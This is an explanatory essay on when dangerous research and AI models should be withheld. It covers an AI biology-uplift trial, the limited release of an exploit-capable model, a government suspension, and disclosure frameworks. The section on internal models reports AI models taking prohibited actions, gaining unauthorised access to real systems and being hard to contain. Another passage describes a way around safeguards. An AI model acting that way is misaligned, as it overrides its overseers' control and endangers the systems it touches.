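Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

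Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Most of that range is above 1, so AI probably improved the chance of success a little, but it may have made no difference or slightly reduced it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, but at the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is statistically compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

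Participants also had trouble using the models well. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial makes it less likely that a mid-2025 model could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist. It also suggests that planning trials exaggerate how much AI helps in practice, although the two kinds of trial measure different things. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong to add the safeguards. The company had to decide before the trial began, and participants could choose among several companies' models, so the trial did not measure Opus 4 separately. A skilled or unusually persistent person might also get more help than the average participant did.

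The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill with them were all improving. The result was already about six months old when they published it in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed a similar threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The company thought the model might save even experts substantial time, and applied classifiers at least as strong as those on Opus 4.

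After nearly a year, Anthropic had better safeguards but still no clear answer about whether its models needed them. The lasting drawback of such a precaution is that a company can keep it for years without anyone settling that question. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to the biology safeguards on an earlier model, Fable 5, that substantially reduced the number of harmless questions they blocked.

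### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic had direct evidence that Mythos Preview had a dangerous ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and built working *exploits*, attacks that use such flaws. In one test, the researchers asked models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. The previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

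The company was more worried that the model could exploit flaws than that it could find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine weaknesses into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

The tests had used real software, but nobody had shown how many criminals would use the model after a general release, or how much damage they would do before developers fixed the flaws. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

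Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compared Mythos Preview to *fuzzers*, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. The argument for withholding the model was that the transition could be dangerous and defenders should have a head start.

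Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic told US officials about the model's abilities and let government bodies and other outsiders test it, but has not described any independent review of the decision not to release the model.

### Who got access, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview |
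| 7 April | About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, with safeguards, and existing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended both new models for everyone after a US government order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to both |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |

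The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use Mythos Preview only for defensive security work, such as searching their own products for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million units of text they entered and $125 per million the model produced. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

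In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said the new partners were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5, which it called a model of the same class "made safe for general use". Questions on certain risky subjects went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have finished the work that week or settled for a lower standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a *universal jailbreak*, a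 method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but that the company expected someone to find one eventually.

The public waited only nine weeks for a model with safeguards, and most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when it was released. The delay is easier to defend as time to build safeguards than as time to fix those flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies would get Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted.

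### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards: essentially, asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

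The detailed account of the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in it. If the account is right, officials withdrew a product from a huge number of users on much weaker evidence than Anthropic had used to withhold Mythos Preview. They also left the company, like outsiders in most such cases, unable to check a claim of danger that it had not seen in full. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

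OpenAI faced similar pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request came within three months of a competitor voluntarily taking the same precaution.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI found the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Such a model can still do a lot of damage to organisations with weak defences.

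In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined public results from about fifteen tests, which mostly measured how well models build exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had not caused a disaster. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received in April. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Still, GPT-5.5's uneventful release is mild evidence that a public model somewhat weaker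 than Mythos Preview does not quickly cause a catastrophe.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But those organisations were suddenly searching much harder, with a great deal of free computing. The maintainers of curl had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI cited Mythos Preview's first results on curl, which were one minor flaw and four false alarms.

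The security startup AISLE said that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, but AISLE's finding suggests that Anthropic's comparison with earlier models depended partly on how hard people had searched.

Even a modest improvement could matter if it makes attacks easier for beginners. An unnamed person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos Preview found more flaws from a simpler request, whereas older models had needed detailed instructions. This may help unskilled attackers much more than skilled ones.

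Anthropic was therefore largely right about exploits, but its claim about finding flaws was less certain. Its forecast of harm is harder to judge because, as with GPT-2, a lack of attacks could mean that the restriction worked. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, developers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That seems a fair description of a serious but manageable danger.

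Other developers were unlikely to stay behind for long. If the earlier trend continued, leading models would reach Mythos Preview's April level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's full range. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The government's concern about GPT-5.6 suggests OpenAI may have caught up sooner, though it does not show that the two models were equally capable. Anthropic had given defenders some months to fix flaws, but how many they could fix depended on how many people they had to check them.

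### Charges of marketing and unequal access

Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic faced accusations that its caution was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results.

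The British tests partly address this complaint, because AISI had no product to sell and had given AI models the same kinds of test since 2023. Anthropic admitted that its claims were hard to verify. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the company could not safely describe them. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose own explainer critics had called alarmist, put himself at "50/50" on the question.

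Anthropic also had a stronger case for restricting its model than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had acted on a general fear about what realistic text might do, whereas Anthropic could name the harm, new attacks on almost all important software. Marketing may have influenced how Anthropic presented the decision, but the tests supported some restriction whatever the motive.

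The charge of unequal access is harder to answer, because many of the first partners were already among the richest technology companies and could secure their products months before smaller competitors had a comparable tool. Anthropic later wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, it had admitted about 200 organisations, well under 1% of that number.

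Starting with companies whose software billions of people use makes sense, because a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update, including people outside the programme. This usual defence is less convincing for a bank that uses the model on its private systems, because other banks get no direct benefit. Anthropic's choice of partners also left out most of the world, and the government's order then restricted access by nationality. When the government began to relent, more than 100 American companies and agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

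The three levels of access introduced in October let security teams apply without being chosen as partners. This is a partial remedy, because Anthropic still sets the conditions and decides who meets them, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners.

### Models that stay inside a company

Anthropic briefly restricted Mythos Preview even among its own staff. Early signs during training had worried the company, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. It wanted to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's systems.

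The model's own misbehaviour is a different hazard from misuse by a customer, and keeping the model from the public does much less to prevent it. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low, though higher than for previous models. It also disclosed that its models had occasionally taken clearly prohibited actions, and that it had discovered late in testing that it might have been underestimating their abilities. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

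On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

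Unlike most of their critics, the employees have seen these models, so their doubts deserve attention. But the report describes opinions rather than measurements, and it does not establish how dangerous the models are or how many staff disagree. A company that keeps such a model for itself also gains an advantage over everyone else, especially if the model speeds up its research, and fewer outsiders can look for problems the staff have missed.

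### What secrecy and law keep researchers from testing

No experiment can settle how much AI helps people make biological weapons, because making one is illegal and indefensible. Hong and colleagues instead used a harmless virus, supplied a laboratory and left out the work of obtaining equipment and materials. They also simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine them into one complete project. These choices made the trial safe and feasible but limited what it could show about a real attempt.

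An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of leading AI developers, so the industry had a say in whether the public saw research about its own products. There is no sign that the industry suppressed anything, and outsiders can at least read the methods and results.

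Company tests are harder to check. For Opus 4, Anthropic withheld some of its results and danger thresholds for weapons, although it showed the complete assessment to its outside testers. It did not publish the attacks it was most worried about, for fear of encouraging someone to try them. Readers can see that a ratio of 5 would have caused alarm but cannot fully examine why.

Information about nuclear weapons is kept even more secret. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models but gives the company only general scores and guidance, so Anthropic does not see all the evidence about them.

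Software researchers can safely attack a copy of a program, but they cannot lawfully break into a working hospital or power station without permission. They build simulated networks instead and have to judge how closely these resemble real ones. Outside testers also cannot easily tell whether a public model that refuses to help with an attack lacks the ability or has been stopped by its safeguards. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, which they usually have to request from the company.

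## Proposed rules for deciding what to withhold

In most of these disputes, people had to decide quickly, when the paper or model was already finished. Several scholars have tried to work out general rules in advance. Most start by comparing how much a disclosure would help people who want to do harm with how much it would help people who want to prevent it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

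The law professor Peter Swire (2004) began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," but people in the Second World War were warned that "loose lips sink ships." Swire thought each slogan was right under some conditions, and he named four combinations of these conditions after the settings where they are common.

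| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

An army that published a map of its minefields would help its enemy and gain almost nothing, so it should keep the map secret. Publishing open source code is better than withholding it, because outsiders find and fix weaknesses that attackers could have found anyway. The decision is harder in cases of information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The usual answer is to tell the defenders privately, through coordinated disclosure or tiered access.

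*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses an imagined pit covered with leaves to explain why computers differ from minefields. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around it and may warn others. A hidden camera can stay useful for longer because intruders may never notice it. *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), a reply to critics on a mailing list, reduces the argument to three variables: how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and how freely they tell each other. Hiding the weaknesses of popular software rarely works for long because anyone can attack a copy at home as often as they like.

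Secrecy also works badly when thousands of people need to know the secret to fix the problem. But Swire thought that once defenders had fixed everything they could, revealing any remaining flaw would mostly help attackers.

These variables are hard to measure. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack pointed out that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. Defenders also have trouble telling what attackers already know, because attackers trade information in secret.

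In software, researchers can measure some of the effects of disclosure afterwards. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had only limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more targets. This supports Swire's point that disclosure can help attackers considerably, but the study did not measure how much sooner users fixed the flaws.

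The person making the estimates may also be biased. Swire argued that government agencies, and companies with monopoly power, tend to keep more information secret than is best for society. The NSA's treatment of Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler is an example, because the officials who wanted secrecy also collected intelligence.

### Harms that nobody can patch

Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from software security when they argued about GPT-2. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed such models to guard against misuse, as they do in information security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped release a copy of GPT-2, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common for software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that practices from software security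 might not suit AI.

Like Swire, Shevlane and Dafoe compared the help to attackers with the help to defenders, but they broke each down further. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have gained the knowledge otherwise and can use it. It therefore most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply a result but could not discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps fairly advanced groups that had not quite reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

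For defenders, the important questions are whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective defence is possible and how hard that defence would be to distribute. Developers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and distribute the patch over the internet. But some flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key locks used in many large buildings. The only complete remedy was to replace those systems, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

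Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are even harder to replace than locks. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. That habit is too useful to give up. Software might detect the imitation, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

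This argument fits voice fraud better than Claude Mythos Preview, whose most alarming ability was exploiting software flaws that developers can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so they meant their framework to inform a decision rather than settle it.

Their most debatable choice was to exclude the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead which decision the whole field should adopt. This is sensible for a journal or professional society that sets rules for many people, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

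It can mislead a single laboratory, though. Suppose four other groups are working on the same problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of publishing within a year whatever the laboratory does. The result then has only about a 24% chance (0.7^4) of staying secret for the year. A researcher who assumes that all the groups will withhold it overestimates that chance about fourfold.

### Pieces of a puzzle

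Lewis and colleagues, in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, similarly advised biologists to predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information, estimate how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

A dangerous project often requires several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues consider the piece that is hardest to find to be the most hazardous. Any one piece matters less while many others are missing. The hazard can also change over time, for example when a technique is about to become much cheaper.

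Under the proposed rules, the weight given to rediscovery depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easily found result or will soon find it, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easily found result can be risky, because most of them might never have found it on their own.

The proposed rules also require stronger reasons for publication when the worst outcome is more severe. In 2001, Australian researchers working on mouse control reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone might use the finding to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise do something similar without seeing the danger. Some experts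 thought the paper had usefully prompted work on smallpox drugs. But Lewis and colleagues thought that a benefit such as raising the alarm might need to be greater to justify publication here than for the type H toxin, because the worst case was a threat to civilisation.

The proposed rules usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it can do more damage than overestimating it. That alone could justify withholding almost anything frightening. But the rules also place a high value on information that clarifies a hazard. This is probably their most useful advice for unproven hazards, because it gives researchers a reason to test whether the hazard is real.

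### A named committee and a review date

A rule for weighing harms does not settle who should apply it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a procedure for deciding this, partly to stop researchers from using vague talk of hazards as an excuse for selective secrecy.

A committee of at least three people considers each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert on the subject. A company's own safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but the company must still name an outside reviewer if it claims the research reduces catastrophic risks. Research used to justify releasing a model or making policy needs a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

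The committee signs a written case with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction, summaries or controlled access could reduce the risk
- which level of disclosure the committee chose (public, redacted, controlled access or delayed release)
- a date or condition for considering wider release

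A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the level of disclosure, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members. People can challenge the restriction, its continuation past the review date or the committee's independence. A challenge triggers a second review by a new committee. At least half of the new committee's members must have taken no part in the original decision.

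This procedure would have helped in several earlier cases. Google gave no date or condition for releasing its circuits, and MIRI announced its policy of private research without mentioning any outside reviewer. The procedure is also useful when a restriction turns out to be right, because outsiders can see who made it and when they will review it.

However, a public log reveals that a secret exists. Navaie thinks the log would let people hold the committee to account without defeating the restriction. That is plausible for a redacted dataset, but less so when the idea itself is the hazard or when a rival mainly needs to know that a solution exists. Naming the committee's members could also expose them to the threats that Craig Gidney feared for people known to hold a secret attack. Up to half of the second committee could be people who made the first decision.

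The procedure is part of a broader code of research practice, which Navaie describes as a proposal that still needs validation. Two people scored three papers against the code and largely agreed, but this tested the scoring system, not the committee. In a separate pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that such committees would often have to judge claims that no outsider had tested.

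### Toxin designs that passed DNA screening

A study led by Microsoft went through most of these steps. Laboratories often order DNA from companies, which screen the orders for sequences that could produce known toxins or pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, investigated whether screening would miss toxins that AI tools had redesigned. In an early test with the protein designer David Baker, they sent redesigned sequences for one toxin to four DNA companies. Nearly all passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The US National Security Council's biosecurity lead read their paper at a workshop and told them they probably should not distribute it.

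Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve biosecurity screening software. They published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the test as a computer simulation that generated thousands of versions of a toxin, most of which might have evaded screening. After the fixes, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

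The team had tested the weakness on real screening software, but had only computer predictions that the redesigned proteins might work. Making the proteins would have provided better evidence at much greater risk. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people in this position to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, and warns that acquiring even part of a dangerous agent could be a crime. The companies could improve their software without that evidence, because the improvement would do little harm even if none of the proteins worked.

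The team still had to decide how much to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says some of the officials and experts consulted wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team chose tiered access, run by the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

IBBIS divides the data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before receiving any data, approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

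The plan also lets IBBIS release material once the risk has fallen and another trusted organisation take over if IBBIS closes. The project's organisers gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. In 2012 nobody managed to set up such a system for the H5N1 papers. The Microsoft team had the advantage of designing one while preparing its manuscript, before a public dispute began.

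The scheme's main weakness is that IBBIS, which judges requests, is not independent of the study, because Tessa Alexanian, one of the study's authors, works there. A sceptic who suspects that the team exaggerated the danger needs permission from IBBIS to see the most sensitive evidence. Allowing appeals to a separate committee, as Navaie suggests, would reduce this problem. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to the AI tools themselves and treats fair access as a principle alongside security.

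Better screening is not a complete defence. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the goal is several layers of control. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that predicting which future synthetic proteins could be dangerous would be a significant challenge. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues have since returned to the limits of such software in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026).

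### Two decisions, without hindsight

In October 2013, no available antitoxin seemed able to stop the type H toxin. Federal scientists wanted the strain so they could test more antitoxins, and attackers might have wanted the sequence. This is Swire's information sharing case, in which disclosure could greatly help both attackers and defenders. The defenders were few and easy to identify, so it was practical to help them without telling everyone.

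Shevlane and Dafoe's questions lead to the same answer. An attacker was unlikely to find the toxin independently, because the strain came from one patient. Antitoxins worked against other types, so a defence seemed possible, and government laboratories were ready to look for one. Lewis and colleagues judged the case after an existing antitoxin had proved effective, so it is fairer to use their general advice to clarify a hazard than their verdict. That advice supports sending the strain to the CDC as early as possible.

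Navaie's procedure would have been less decisive. The journal's plan to release the sequence once there was a working antitoxin would have met the procedure's requirement for a release date or condition. But the committee would also have had to consider controlled access, and the scientists whose requests Stephen Arnon turned down could have demanded a second review. On this evidence, the rules support withholding the sequence from the public and sharing the strain with qualified laboratories.

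The rules are much less clear about Google's quantum circuits. In March 2026 no computer could run them, and defenders mainly needed Google's estimates, so publishing the circuits would have helped neither side much at first. This falls under "public domain" in Swire's table, where secrecy makes little difference. But the table doesn't account for change over time, and the circuits could become very useful to an attacker if someone built a computer that could run them before people had replaced their cryptography.

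Swire wrote in 2001 that hiding would become more important if mathematicians broke RSA, because defenders would have no fundamentally strong method left. Post-quantum cryptography gives them one, but they need years to install it.

Lewis and colleagues' advice favours publication more clearly. The machine was the hardest missing piece, and its first owners would probably be governments or large companies, which could afford to find good circuits themselves. They would also be above Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, which again favours publication. But their question about the whole field can support withholding. If every team had withheld its circuits, as Google urged, the secret might have lasted much longer than the two months it took a French researcher to publish a match.

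### Rediscovery and checking

Google's researchers did not expect their secret to last the year, and they had better information than any of these rules would have given them. Shevlane and Dafoe, and Lewis and colleagues, consider rediscovery, but mainly by attackers. In several of the cases above, the secret came out because other researchers found and published it. Navaie's five-part case does not cover how soon that might happen.

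The rules also do little to establish whether a hazard is real. Swire, like Shevlane and Dafoe, mostly compares the effects of disclosing something that works, rather than asking whether it works. Navaie's committee must judge how plausible a hazard is, but it does not have to arrange a test, and its members may have little evidence. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios.

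None of the rules sets a definite threshold for evidence either. The US biosecurity board's 2012 criteria were somewhat more specific, since they generally required a direct and near-term danger. A single threshold for every field would probably be a mistake, but a committee could state its own threshold in each case so that people would know what evidence might change its mind.

It would help if the committee added to Navaie's written case an estimate of when someone else is likely to publish the same result, and a test that might disprove the danger, with who will run it and by when. Google's team would have had to admit how briefly it expected its secret to last, and Arnon would have had to say when someone would test the type H toxin against other antitoxins. Some ideas, such as MIRI's private theories, are harder to test safely, so a committee would have to rely on a trusted critic.
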